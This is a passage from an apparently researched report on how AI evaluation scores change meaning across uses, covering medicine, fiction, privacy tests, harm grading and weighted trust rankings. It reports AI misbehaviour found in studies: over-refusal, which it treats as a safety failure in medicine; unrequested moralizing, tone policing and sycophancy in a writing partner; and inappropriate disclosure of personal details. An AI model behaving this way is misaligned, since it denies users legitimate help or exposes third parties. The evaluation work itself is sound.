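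The passage isn't a refusal, so over-refusal is zero in both uses. If the model had instead replied, "I can't find a drug called Quellarin, so I have left it out," that would be an over-refusal for a novelist who asked for an invented drug, but a sensible abstention for a doctor who mistyped a drug's name. The definition of over-refusal is the same in both uses, but the evaluator has to decide for each one which requests are harmless.

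The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations with chatbots, includes any reply that fails to engage with the request as the context requires, such as a change of subject. By that definition, a model partly refuses if it writes the story but has Ruth see her doctor instead of taking Quellarin, and a script that searches for "I can't" would miss this.

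Of the types of failure, disclosure changes least in meaning between medicine and creative writing. In both, information about a real person reaches someone who shouldn't have it. A detector that flags every name next to a diagnosis would wrongly flag a story about a fictional patient, and it couldn't distinguish telling a patient's cardiologist from telling their employer. *CIMemories* tests whether models share personal details only where appropriate. It uses invented user profiles with more than 100 details each, where a detail may be essential for one task and inappropriate for another. Leading models revealed details inappropriately at rates of up to 69%.

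### When a factuality score is valid

A metric is valid for a use if a better score means the output serves that use better. Evaluators can calculate a score whether or not the metric is valid, so they can't judge validity from the score alone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that readers praise an invention as originality in fiction but condemn the same invention as fabrication in a factual answer.

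*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into a list of 11 types of hallucination. Its fabrication category covers made-up things and unverifiable claims about real things, but excludes creative fiction. Adding details that the source doesn't contain counts as an error only in tasks that require the model to stick to the source, such as summarising. Other types also apply to stories, including self-contradiction, pointless repetition, and ignoring the requested length, subject or tone.

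The exclusion for fiction is too broad in that it also covers invented claims about real people. A story in which a named, living doctor poisons her patients could seriously harm that doctor.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to detect these errors and tested them on 2,248 outputs from many kinds of task. They scored each type of error with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged outputs that really contain the error) and recall (the share of outputs with the error that the detector flags):

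$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Their main detector reached an F1 of 81% for invented entities, 74% for self-contradiction and only 47% for broken task requirements. A publisher that used it would find the inventions its authors asked for more reliably than the instructions the model ignored.

Factuality scores still apply to the parts of a creative work that the reader is meant to believe. Imagine a novel about the London cholera outbreak of 1854, with an author's note at the end explaining what really happened. The nurse at the centre of the story can be invented, but the dates in the note should be right. Suppose two models each write such a book with 200 checkable statements:

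| Model | True statements in the story | True statements in the note | Score for the whole book | Score for the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 180 | 18 of 20 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 80 of 180 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 70% |

B ranks far ahead on the whole-book score because it invented less, but A ranks ahead on the score for the note, where truth matters most. Historical facts inside the story are harder to classify. A wrong date is a mistake if the author asked for an accurate setting but not if they asked for an alternative history, so the evaluator needs to see the author's instructions as well as the text.

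A model that scores better on factuality could even write worse fiction. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, studied two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They disabled one component at a time by replacing its output with its average value, and identified the ten whose loss most reduced the creativity of the models' stories. They then disabled the same components while the models answered trivia questions. For several of them, this raised accuracy much more than disabling randomly chosen components did.

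Glazer and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated creative stories from plain ones. Shifting the activity toward the creative end made stories more surprising and trivia answers less accurate, and shifting it the other way did the reverse. This direction was similar to the one separating wrong trivia answers from right ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

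The experiments in which Glazer and colleagues changed the models are better evidence than these similarities, because even supposedly unrelated directions can overlap a good deal. As a control, they compared the creative direction with one for positive and negative film reviews, which should have been unrelated. The similarity was -0.07 in Llama but -0.46 in Qwen. The measure of surprise is also imperfect, because it records how far the meaning of each sentence is from the one before, and a rambling story can score highly too. A high factuality score is no evidence that a model writes good fiction, but it would be premature to assume that the most truthful of today's large models writes the dullest fiction.

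### What authors still need from a model

Not everything in creative writing has to be true, but several other requirements still apply, including privacy. If an author tells a model about a friend's illness and the model gives the same illness, job and home town to a character in a published story, calling it fiction doesn't protect the friend's privacy.

Stereotyping is harder to score in stories than in BBQ, the bias test in which "not enough information" can be the right answer. A model writing about a secretary has to give that character specific traits, so one stereotypical secretary isn't necessarily a failure. Neither is a bigoted villain, if the plot needs one. Evaluators have to look for patterns across many stories. If a model writes 200 hospital stories and, unprompted, makes nearly every nurse a woman and nearly every surgeon a man, an evaluator can reasonably count that against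 it.

Copying matters more in creative writing than in most other uses, and a factuality score can't detect it. A story whose events are all invented may still reproduce another writer's paragraphs. Zhang's experiment with 12 judge prompts showed that verdicts on copyrighted text can be unstable. A test of copying therefore needs an exact rule, such as a limit on how many consecutive words may match a published work. Such a rule would miss close paraphrases, but different judges would apply it the same way.

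Writers also need the model to follow their instructions without taking over. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a writing partner in 24 sessions, one for each combination of four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) and six subjects, from serial killers to making breakfast. In every session they sent five prepared messages, each meant to provoke one kind of unwanted behaviour. The three researchers then judged separately whether each behaviour had appeared, and the majority judgement was used. The last column gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa.

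| Behaviour | Share of sessions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 91.7% | 0.11 |
| Anchoring (clinging to earlier ideas or stock formulas) | 41.7% | 0.39 |
| Repeating itself when the writer is stuck | 33.3% | 0.37 |
| Moralizing | 25.0% | 0.45 |
| Tone policing (softening strong emotion) | 20.8% | 0.63 |

The sycophancy figure is of limited use. Li and colleagues tested for sycophancy by asking whether brushing one's teeth with soda was a creative idea, which has little to do with writing. A model that praises that idea might still criticise a weak plot. The raters also had low agreement, measured by kappa, on what counted as excessive praise, although kappa tends to be low when almost every vote is "yes".

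The test for moralizing is closer to what an author needs. Li and colleagues told the model that the hero should realise that lying was the only way to save the day, and checked whether it added an unrequested lesson. It did so in five of the 12 sessions on harmless subjects and one of the 12 on dark ones. These numbers are small, and many children's authors want a moral. A lesson is a failure only if the author didn't ask for one, so even within creative writing the same paragraph can be right for one book and wrong for another. The study tested only one model, so it can't show how models would rank.

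### Grading harm in medicine

An error count gives a wrong postcode in a medical summary the same weight as a missing blood thinner, so evaluators ask clinicians to grade the harm an error could do. The World Health Organization's scale for this runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used it to grade 259 deliberately bad recommendations and judged that 13 would do no harm.

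Grading the statements a model makes still leaves out the ones it should have made. If a summary of Ruth's record said only that she is 58, its factual support would be 100%, but her doctor wouldn't learn about the blood thinner.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, count omissions directly. Their benchmark has 100 cases based on questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, and the distance from the midpoint of 5 gives the severity of getting that action wrong:

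| Rating | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Leaving the action out | Severe, moderate, mild |
| 6, 5, 4 | None | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | Recommending the action | Mild, moderate, severe |

The 24 systems in the main analysis gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A model that refused every medical question would get the same score without saying anything false, so over-refusal in this use is a safety failure as well as an inconvenience.

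Some of the omissions are debatable. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it, and many of the missing actions concerned counselling or follow-up. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that "error" fits best if a doctor follows the advice as though it were complete. A doctor who wants one more idea to consider loses much less when the model leaves out routine follow-up, so the seriousness of an omission depends on the use even within medicine.

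The physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, but that figure treats ratings of 7 (mild harm), 8 (moderate harm) and 9 (severe harm) as agreeing with each other. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by calling an error severe only if all three physicians did. This caution is sensible because the two radiologists in SaFE-Scale differed widely over which answers were high-risk.

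### How MedVAL turns risk into action

A hospital also needs to know what to do with a text once someone has graded it. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, tie each grade to an action. Twelve physicians graded 840 model-written texts on this scale:

| Level | Risk | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Use the text without expert review |
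| 2 | Low | Review is optional |
| 3 | Moderate | An expert must review the text |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite the text |

The texts included answers to questions about medicines, summaries of radiology reports, Spanish translations of hospital records and notes on conversations between doctors and patients. The physicians looked for hallucinations, omissions and misplaced certainty, such as exaggerated urgency. If the passage about Ruth were a clinical summary, it would probably be rated level 4, because it could lead directly to an unsafe decision. On the same scale, the short story would need an expert rewrite, which suggests that the scale isn't valid for fiction.

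Fabricated claims made up 46% of the errors the physicians found, and missing claims 14%. These shares don't show how real systems fail, because Aali and colleagues told the models to insert errors of varying severity. The researchers needed enough texts at every level of severity to test whether a grader could tell the levels apart.

Several physicians graded the same 90 texts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. It was only 0.56 for the task of condensing a patient's message into a single question, perhaps because physicians disagree about which details the question can leave out.

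MedVAL trains language models to do this grading. GPT-4o writes texts with errors of a chosen severity, then estimates the severity by comparing each text with its source material. Other models learn from the examples where the chosen and estimated severity nearly match, so the training needs no physicians. Across the five models that Aali and colleagues trained, average F1 rose from 37% to 51% for the four levels, and from 66% to 83% for the decision between safe (levels 1 and 2) and unsafe (levels 3 and 4).

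The smallest models account for most of that improvement. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B caught 9% of the unsafe texts, and afterwards it caught 92%. GPT-4o was already good at the safe-or-unsafe decision, and training changed the kind of mistake it made:

| GPT-4o | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts it caught | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Safe texts it passed | 86.1% | 90.6% |
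| F1 | 85.8% | 84.9% |

F1 hardly changed, but the trained version missed about a fifth of the unsafe texts instead of a sixth. It also sent fewer safe texts for review. Which version is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. All these models are old, so current ones may grade better, but any F1 score can obscure the same trade-off.

On the 90 shared texts, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority grade about as well as a single physician did, within a margin of five points. This is a good result because the single physician had an advantage: their own vote counted towards the majority. The result also means the model's four-level grades will be least reliable where physicians disagree.

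### When people judge the same request differently

Context also changes judgements about harmful requests. A company could use a convincing fake bank email to train its staff to spot fraud, but a thief could use the same email to steal. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much context affects people's judgements of such requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's description, the benchmark pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the resulting 900 items.

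Context changed people's judgements (p < 0.0001). That is good evidence of an effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, and some effect was almost certain because the researchers wrote the contexts to be safe or unsafe. The study is more useful for checking whether models take context into account. When the majority's verdict differs between the two contexts, a model that ignores context gives the same verdict in both, so it scores 50% on those pairs. The seven models agreed with the majority on 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of all items.

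So the models took at least some account of context. But the commercial models often disagreed with people in the safe contexts, where caution leads to over-refusal. An evaluator using only the bare requests would have counted many of those refusals as correct. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may match people's judgements more closely.

Personal advice raises the same problem, because an answer can be safe for one reader and risky for another. In *Safe for Whom*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to general questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a user profile written by someone who had worked in healthcare or finance.

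The same answers averaged about 5 ("safe") without a user profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone poor, isolated and chronically ill. For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five personal details to the user's question so that the models could adapt their answers, but this didn't fully close the gap.

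No panel of experts checked o3's ratings, so the two-point drop may be too large or too small. A judge given a long list of someone's problems may rate any advice as less safe. Still, the experiment shows that a safety score of 5 can depend on an unstated assumption that the user is healthy and financially secure. A hospital where most patients are neither should give the judge realistic patient profiles.

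### Tailored tests with a shared core

If scores lose or change their meaning from one use to another, each use needs some tests of its own. *Walking a Tightrope* (Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues, 2023) was an early call for better metrics for medicine and law. *DICE* (Shrivastava and Aoyagui, 2025) proposes a general way to organise such metrics, but it is a position paper and has no experimental results showing that the method picks better models.

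DICE starts with five dimensions for every use: following instructions, coherence, consistency when the prompt changes, honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge, and the cost of running it. The people who will rely on the model then add their own. A psychiatrist might test whether the model discourages self-harm, agrees with delusions, diagnoses accurately, accepts correction and lets a human interrupt. A school might test whether the model knows the syllabus, fits the school's teaching methods, follows a teacher's marking scheme and can explain its grades.

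Shrivastava and Aoyagui leave accuracy out of the shared list because tasks such as creative writing and brainstorming often have no correct answer. They also leave out bias and fairness because these terms cover too many things. Instead, they ask each group of users to define something narrower, such as a gap in performance between demographic groups.

The main objection to tailored tests is that nobody can compare their results across uses. If a model scores 85 on a hospital's test and 80 on a publisher's, it isn't necessarily better at medicine than at fiction. A company that wants one model for several departments can't simply compare the scores, and a developer can advertise whichever test makes its model look best. DICE addresses this objection with shared dimensions that everyone measures and can use to compare models.

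This answer works only if everyone also measures them in the same way, which DICE doesn't require. Shrivastava and Aoyagui suggest that a creative writer could measure robustness by how many exact words two answers share, and prefer a low score because variety is welcome. A hospital could measure it by how similar the answers are in meaning, and prefer a high score. Both would report "robustness", but their scores would measure largely different things.

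A better arrangement would be to standardize the prompts and the measurement for each shared dimension, publish the raw results, and let each user decide what range is acceptable. If a model's answers to reworded questions have an average similarity of 0.7, a hospital may find that too low and a novelist too high, but both can compare it with another model's score of 0.9.

The list of shared dimensions would also be better if it included disclosure of personal details, which kept its meaning in both uses of the passage about Ruth. A test for it would suit both hospitals and publishers. The list rightly omits accuracy, but this means a model could lead on all five shared dimensions and still recommend the wrong dose, so a hospital needs its own tests before it chooses a model.

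## How weighting the same scores for different uses changes the ranking

An organisation that has chosen its tests still has to decide how much each one counts. A weight profile gives each trust metric a share of the total, with the shares adding up to one. If $w_i$ is the weight on metric $i$ and $s_i$ is a model's score on it, the model's overall score for that use is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

Deniz and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100 on nine groups of tests, where higher is always better. The table shows six of these scores for two OpenAI models, with invented weights for a hospital and a coding assistant. Adversarial robustness means giving correct answers when someone has subtly altered the text, and jailbreak robustness means resisting prompts designed to get around safety training.

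| Tests | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o | Hospital weight | Coding weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 83.9 | 77.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Privacy | 69.4 | 91.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Safety alignment | 95.6 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Code security | 79.7 | 73.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial robustness | 71.6 | 62.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 90.2 | 51.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

With the hospital weights, GPT-5 mini scores 80.4 (0.4 × 83.9 + 0.4 × 69.4 + 0.2 × 95.6) and GPT-4o scores 86.9. With the coding weights, GPT-5 mini still scores 80.4, but GPT-4o scores 63.4.

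Deniz and colleagues call the first model "GPT-5", but they tested GPT-5 mini. They finished testing it on 11 November 2025, four days after they finished testing GPT-4o. Their "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, and their "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, so the results are weak evidence about these companies' largest models. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. The paper presents the 21.7-point drop in privacy from GPT-4o to "GPT-5" as a regression between generations, but it compares a full-size model with a small one.

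The gap between two models under any weight profile is the weighted sum of their differences:

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i).$$

GPT-5 mini scores 38.8 points higher than GPT-4o on jailbreak robustness and 21.7 points lower on privacy. They differ by no more than 9 points on any other metric, so their order depends mostly on the weights given to jailbreak robustness and privacy. If the hospital moved 15% of its total weight to jailbreak robustness and reduced the other three weights in proportion, GPT-5 mini would overtake GPT-4o.

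Deniz and colleagues' own healthcare profile also emphasises hallucination, privacy and safety, but it puts GPT-5 mini ahead, 81.2 to 80.7, probably because it still gives some weight to the other six groups of tests. Either profile could be right for a real hospital, because people will try to jailbreak a chatbot open to the public but probably not a tool that only a few doctors can use.

Weights matter less when the same models do well on everything. Across the 121 models Deniz and colleagues tested, privacy scores had little relationship with most other scores. Models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests, although the correlation between the two scores was moderate (-0.39). Shifting weight between such metrics will usually change the ranking.

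### Six uses and four leaders

Deniz and colleagues took the 15 models with the highest plain averages and ranked them again under six profiles, one of which weights everything equally.

| Profile | What it emphasises | First | Second | GPT-4o's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | GPT-5 mini, 81.8 | Gemini 3 Flash, 80.6 | 7 |
| Healthcare | Hallucination, privacy, safety | Claude Haiku 4.5, 81.6 | GPT-5 mini, 81.2 | 3 |
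| Code assistant | Code security, adversarial and jailbreak robustness | GPT-5 mini, 82.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 79.8 | 14 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, over-refusal, unfamiliar input | Gemini 3 Flash, 83.5 | GPT-5 mini, 82.1 | 5 |
| Content moderator | Safety, jailbreak robustness, over-refusal | GPT-5 mini, 86.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 85.4 | 12 |
| Research | Privacy, fairness, factuality | GPT-4o, 80.3 | Gemini 3 Flash, 78.2 | 1 |

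Four models rank first in at least one profile. Kendall's tau between two profiles averages 0.455, which means that about 28 of the 105 pairs of models (27%) switch order between one profile and another on average. A model's best and worst ranks differ by 6.2 places on average.

Some of these changes in rank matter little in practice. GPT-5 mini never ranks below third and is never more than 2.4 points behind the leader, so a company that chose it for all six uses would lose very little by these scores. Choosing GPT-4o for everything would be riskier, because it is 9.1 points behind the leader as a coding assistant. The gap in points is therefore useful to consider alongside the change in rank.

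The 15 models' unweighted averages were also close, ranging from 75.0 to 81.8, and rankings change easily when scores are this similar. The paper describes the profiles in words but doesn't give the weights, so readers can't easily tell whether "emphasising" privacy means giving it 20% of the total or 40%.

Reweighting doesn't always change the ranking much. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well models use financial tools, averages nine metrics, six of which depend on an LLM judge. It reports that the ranking barely changed when the six judged metrics as a group got half the weight and the other three got the other half. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.79 to 0.83, but similar rises for other models would leave the order unchanged.

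### Ten thousand random weightings

The results could depend on which six profiles were chosen, so Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. The full rankings stayed fairly close to the equal-weight ranking, with an average tau of 0.775, meaning about 11% of model pairs switched order. In 82% of the draws, the top model was one of the same four (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B or Claude Haiku 4.5).

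The order near the top was much less stable. Eight models came first at least once, and the top five under random weights included, on average, only about two thirds of the models in the equal-weights top five. The equal-weights average can therefore be used to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose which strong model suits a given use.

The tau of 0.775 isn't directly comparable with the 0.455 from the six profiles. It covers all the models, including many that are too far apart to swap places, and it compares each random ranking with the equal-weights ranking in the middle.

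Random weights also rarely resemble a specialised use. Each of the nine groups of tests gets 11% of the weight on average, and the chance that any particular three get a combined 90% or more is about 1 in 43,000. A set of 10,000 draws will probably contain no profile as concentrated on the same groups as the invented hospital's. The random weightings show what happens when a buyer has no idea which tests matter, but most buyers have some idea.

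### Preference sampling

Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, turned random weighting into a way of choosing a model. Steinle works at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and calls the method preference sampling. It works like this:

1. Put each model's scores on all the metrics in a table.
2. Draw a random set of weights that reflects what the user cares about.
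3. Calculate every model's weighted sum and record which model wins.
4. Repeat thousands of times. A model's trustworthiness score is the share of draws it wins.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to one. The user controls it with one number per metric, called alpha. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the alphas, the average weight on metric $i$ and its variance are

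$$m_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{m_i(1 - m_i)}{\alpha_0 + 1}.$$

The relative sizes of the alphas set the average weights, and a larger total makes the weights vary less. With alphas of 5, 3 and 3, the first metric gets 45% of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of 14 points. With alphas of 50, 30 and 30, the average is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 5 points. A user who is sure of the weights would choose larger alphas.

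Steinle demonstrated the method on the old scores from *TrustLLM* and *DecodingTrust*. With all six TrustLLM alphas set to 1, GPT-4 won 44.8% of the draws. Raising the alpha for privacy to 2 put Llama 2 first with 44.0%, and raising it to 10 increased its share to 99.3%.

A weighted average reflects what the user wants through its weights. Steinle's argument that preference sampling is better than averaging, because an average leaves out the user's preferences, therefore applies only to plain averages. Averaging a model's weighted sums over all the draws gives $\sum_i m_i s_i$, the weighted sum of its scores $s_i$ with the average weights $m_i$. Sampling adds information only through the count of wins, which shows how often a change in the weights would change the choice.

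Counting wins also treats a narrow win the same as a large one. With weights that favour robustness, GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 by 71.9 to 71.8 on the DecodingTrust scores and gets full credit, while GPT-3.5 gets none. Steinle acknowledges that the method can penalise models that often come second.

The effect is stronger in TrustLLM, where Steinle counted wins twice, first within each dimension and then across dimensions. ChatGPT had the second-highest average for robustness, at 79.8%, but its robustness score after sampling was 0.0%. Baidu's Ernie came second overall by averaging but won no draws. Open Assistant came 17th of 21 by averaging but won 9.8% of the draws because it led on fairness, though a buyer would probably still prefer Ernie.

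The share of wins also depends on which other models are compared, since two similar models can take wins from each other. Because it only compares models with each other, it can't replace an acceptance threshold.

### What Pareto optimality can rule out

A buyer can sometimes eliminate models without choosing any weights. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Then every difference in the gap formula is zero or positive, so no weight profile can put the dominated model ahead. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal. According to *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), a paper on choosing models for AI agents, removing dominated options before weighting the rest is standard practice in decision analysis.

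Discarding the models that aren't Pareto optimal often removes few of them. Steinle found that 11 of the 21 TrustLLM models were Pareto optimal when he averaged the lower-level scores, as were seven of the eight DecodingTrust models. On the scores that Deniz and colleagues published, all 15 top models are Pareto optimal. With nine groups of tests, nearly every good model is better than each competitor at something.

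Preference sampling ruled out more models. Even with up to 100 million draws, only five of the 11 TrustLLM models and four of the seven DecodingTrust models ever ranked first. Steinle concludes that the others would never be any user's best choice.

A model that never ranks first under any weighting can still be the best choice for some users, because not every user's preferences are a weighted sum. Suppose model A scores 100 on safety and 0 on privacy, B scores 0 and 100, and C scores 45 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both metrics, but with weights that add up to 1, C never ranks first because either A or B always gets at least 50. Yet a user who needs at least 40 on both metrics can only choose C.

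Something similar happens with real scores. Gemma 4 26B never ranks above fourth in Deniz and colleagues' six profiles, but it is the only one of the 15 models to score at least 70 on all nine groups of tests.

### Minimum scores before weighting

A weighted sum lets high scores make up for a dangerously low one. With the hospital weights, a model that scores 95 on hallucination and privacy but 40 on safety gets 84, which is higher than GPT-5 mini's score. Giving safety a larger weight makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on value judgements in model evaluation, notes that vetoes and strict priorities need a different specification from an additive score.

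The usual remedy is to set minimum scores, exclude any model that falls below one, and apply the weights only to the rest. With the invented hospital weights, GPT-4o ranks first of the 15 models, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 83.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 83.2. But GPT-4o scores only 51.4 on jailbreak robustness and DeepSeek-R1 only 51.8. If the hospital requires at least 60, both are excluded and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks first, even though jailbreak robustness has no weight in the final score.

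The same approach works for practical limits. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for choosing and documenting models in high-stakes fields, normally subtracts weighted penalties for cost and delay. A team with a fixed budget can instead exclude models that exceed it and record the limit next to the weights.

When a model must reach a minimum score, a small difference near that minimum can decide whether it qualifies. If the minimum is 60, a model that scores 59 is excluded and one that scores 61 is accepted, although another run of the test might reverse them. The evaluator therefore needs to justify the minimum by the harm that errors would cause, and to use enough test items to tell which side of it a model is on.

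### Whether the scales are comparable

An evaluator who adds up scores assumes that a point means the same thing on every metric. If privacy has a weight of 0.4 and safety 0.2, one extra point for privacy makes up for two lost points for safety. This exchange is reasonable only if the evaluator knows what a point on each test represents.

Equal weights don't give metrics equal influence either. Among the 20 models with the highest averages in the data from Deniz and colleagues, jailbreak scores range from 47.4 to 99.5, while scores on unfamiliar input range only from 82.4 to 91.6. Jailbreak scores have almost six times the range, so they affect the order far more, even when a profile gives both metrics the same weight.

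*MERCI Cards* deals with this by rescaling each metric so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. This gives every metric the same range, but it makes the result depend on who else is being compared. Suppose safety and privacy have equal weights:

| Model | Safety | Privacy | Combined score without D | Combined score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
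| C | 70 | 55 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| D | 70 | 20 | | 0.00 |

Adding D to the comparison moves A ahead of B, even though no buyer would choose D. D's very low privacy score widens the scale, which shrinks A's ten-point disadvantage on privacy. Fixed end points prevent this. For example, the evaluator could define 0 as the worst acceptable error rate and 1 as the rate a careful professional achieves.

Each score may also contain weights that the buyer never sees. The hallucination score of Deniz and colleagues is the plain average of seven tests, which include trivia questions and checks on whether a summary matches its source. A hospital that wants summaries of patient records cares mostly about the summary checks. If it puts 40% of its total weight on the combined score, each test gets just under 6%, so the hospital would do better to weight the tests individually.

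### Choosing weights to favour a model

Eight models each ranked first under at least one of the 10,000 random weightings. By choosing the weights after seeing the results, each model's developer could advertise it as "the most trustworthy model" without altering the scores.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests whether language models can stand in for survey respondents and compares them with simple statistical models. One of its alternative weighting profiles, labelled "LLM-favoured", puts more weight on the parts of the test where language models do well. With those weights, the best language model clearly beats a statistical model fitted to other respondents, while the two are level under the default weights. A statistical model fitted to the same respondents beats every language model under all the weightings.

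Fixing the weights before testing is the simplest protection against choosing them to favor a particular model. Ideally, the people who set them should not know which models do well on which metrics, because a developer who already knows its model's strengths can still choose weights that favor it. Publishing the weights and the separate scores lets others recalculate the ranking based on their own priorities.

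People are rarely certain of exact weights, so a range is also useful. Suppose the hospital decides that hallucination and privacy should each get between 30% and 50%, with the rest going to safety. The gap between two models is a linear function of the weights, so its largest and smallest values are at the corners of the range, and the hospital needs to check only four combinations. GPT-4o leads GPT-5 mini by 3.7 to 9.3 points across this range, so the hospital doesn't need to settle on exact weights to rank these two models on these three tests.

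*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* suggests a way to find the range of weights when people struggle to put numbers on their priorities. Evaluators choose which of two responses they prefer overall, and each choice rules out the weights that would have given the opposite result. The method then gives a verdict on a new pair only if all the remaining weights produce the same one. If an evaluator's choices contradict each other, no weights fit them all, and the method returns to the original range.

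A published ranking can separate the results that stay the same when the weights change from those that don't. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how models change their tone when prompted, does this well. The same four models ranked at the top and the same two at the bottom under every combined score tested. The paper describes the order within the top three as an artefact of the weights.

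### Rankings for particular prompts and topics

A ranking also depends on the mix of prompts behind each score. On the website LMArena (now called Arena), visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 of these votes and found that about 30% concerned programming and software development. More than 1,000 of the prompts were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. The overall ranking weights each kind of prompt by how often it appears.

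Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose and weight groups of prompts and see how the ranking changes. This works when each group has plenty of votes. For narrower uses, researchers estimate how a model's score depends on the prompt.

Many of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and turns the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let the scores vary with the prompt:

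$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A(x) - \theta_B(x))}}, \qquad \theta_A(x) = \beta_{0A} + \sum_k x_k \beta_{kA}.$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if the prompt has tag $k$, such as "code" or "creative writing", and 0 otherwise. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's on untagged prompts, A wins 62% of the time. If the code tag lowers A's score by 0.8 relative to B's, the gap becomes -0.3 and A wins 43% of the time.

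Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied this to ten models and about 140,000 Arena votes. They also calculated which ranks for each model were consistent with the data. If two of the ten models are reliably better than a given model and three are reliably worse, it could rank anywhere from third to seventh.

| Model | Complex coding prompts | Creative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 10th (10 to 10) | 1st (1 to 1) |
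| Qwen-Max | 2nd (1 to 3) | 9th (4 to 10) |

These are large reversals, but most differences were less certain. For prompts tagged only "creative writing", six of the ten models could have been first. The method also assumes that the effects of tags add up. Grok 4 ranks last in complex coding when six tags are combined, but it wasn't last on any of them alone. Several small weaknesses may accumulate like this, or the assumption may exaggerate their combined effect. The range of possible ranks covers only random variation in the votes, not this uncertainty.

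An earlier method does not assume that effects add up. In *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models Evaluation*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate a model's score on a prompt from its results on similar prompts. They ranked five older models on four medical and biological subjects, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4o mini was best in all four, but the order of the middle models varied by subject. Alpaca, for example, ranked below Llama 2 in anatomy but did well in college biology.

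Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and predict a score for each of 130 models. They replaced the part that produces text with one that outputs the scores. To rank models for a particular use, they sampled prompts from that use, predicted how often each model would beat each other model, averaged the predictions across prompts, and fit a single ranking to the averages.

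Predicting a ranking for a specific use takes far less data from that use than collecting votes for it. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts are about SQL, a database language, so collecting enough votes for a separate SQL ranking would take months. In tests on mathematics and Chinese-language prompts, the predicted rankings came close to the best achievable accuracy with 100 to 250 prompts and no new votes. In January 2025, a system that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score reached first place on the Arena leaderboard, 25 points above the best single model.

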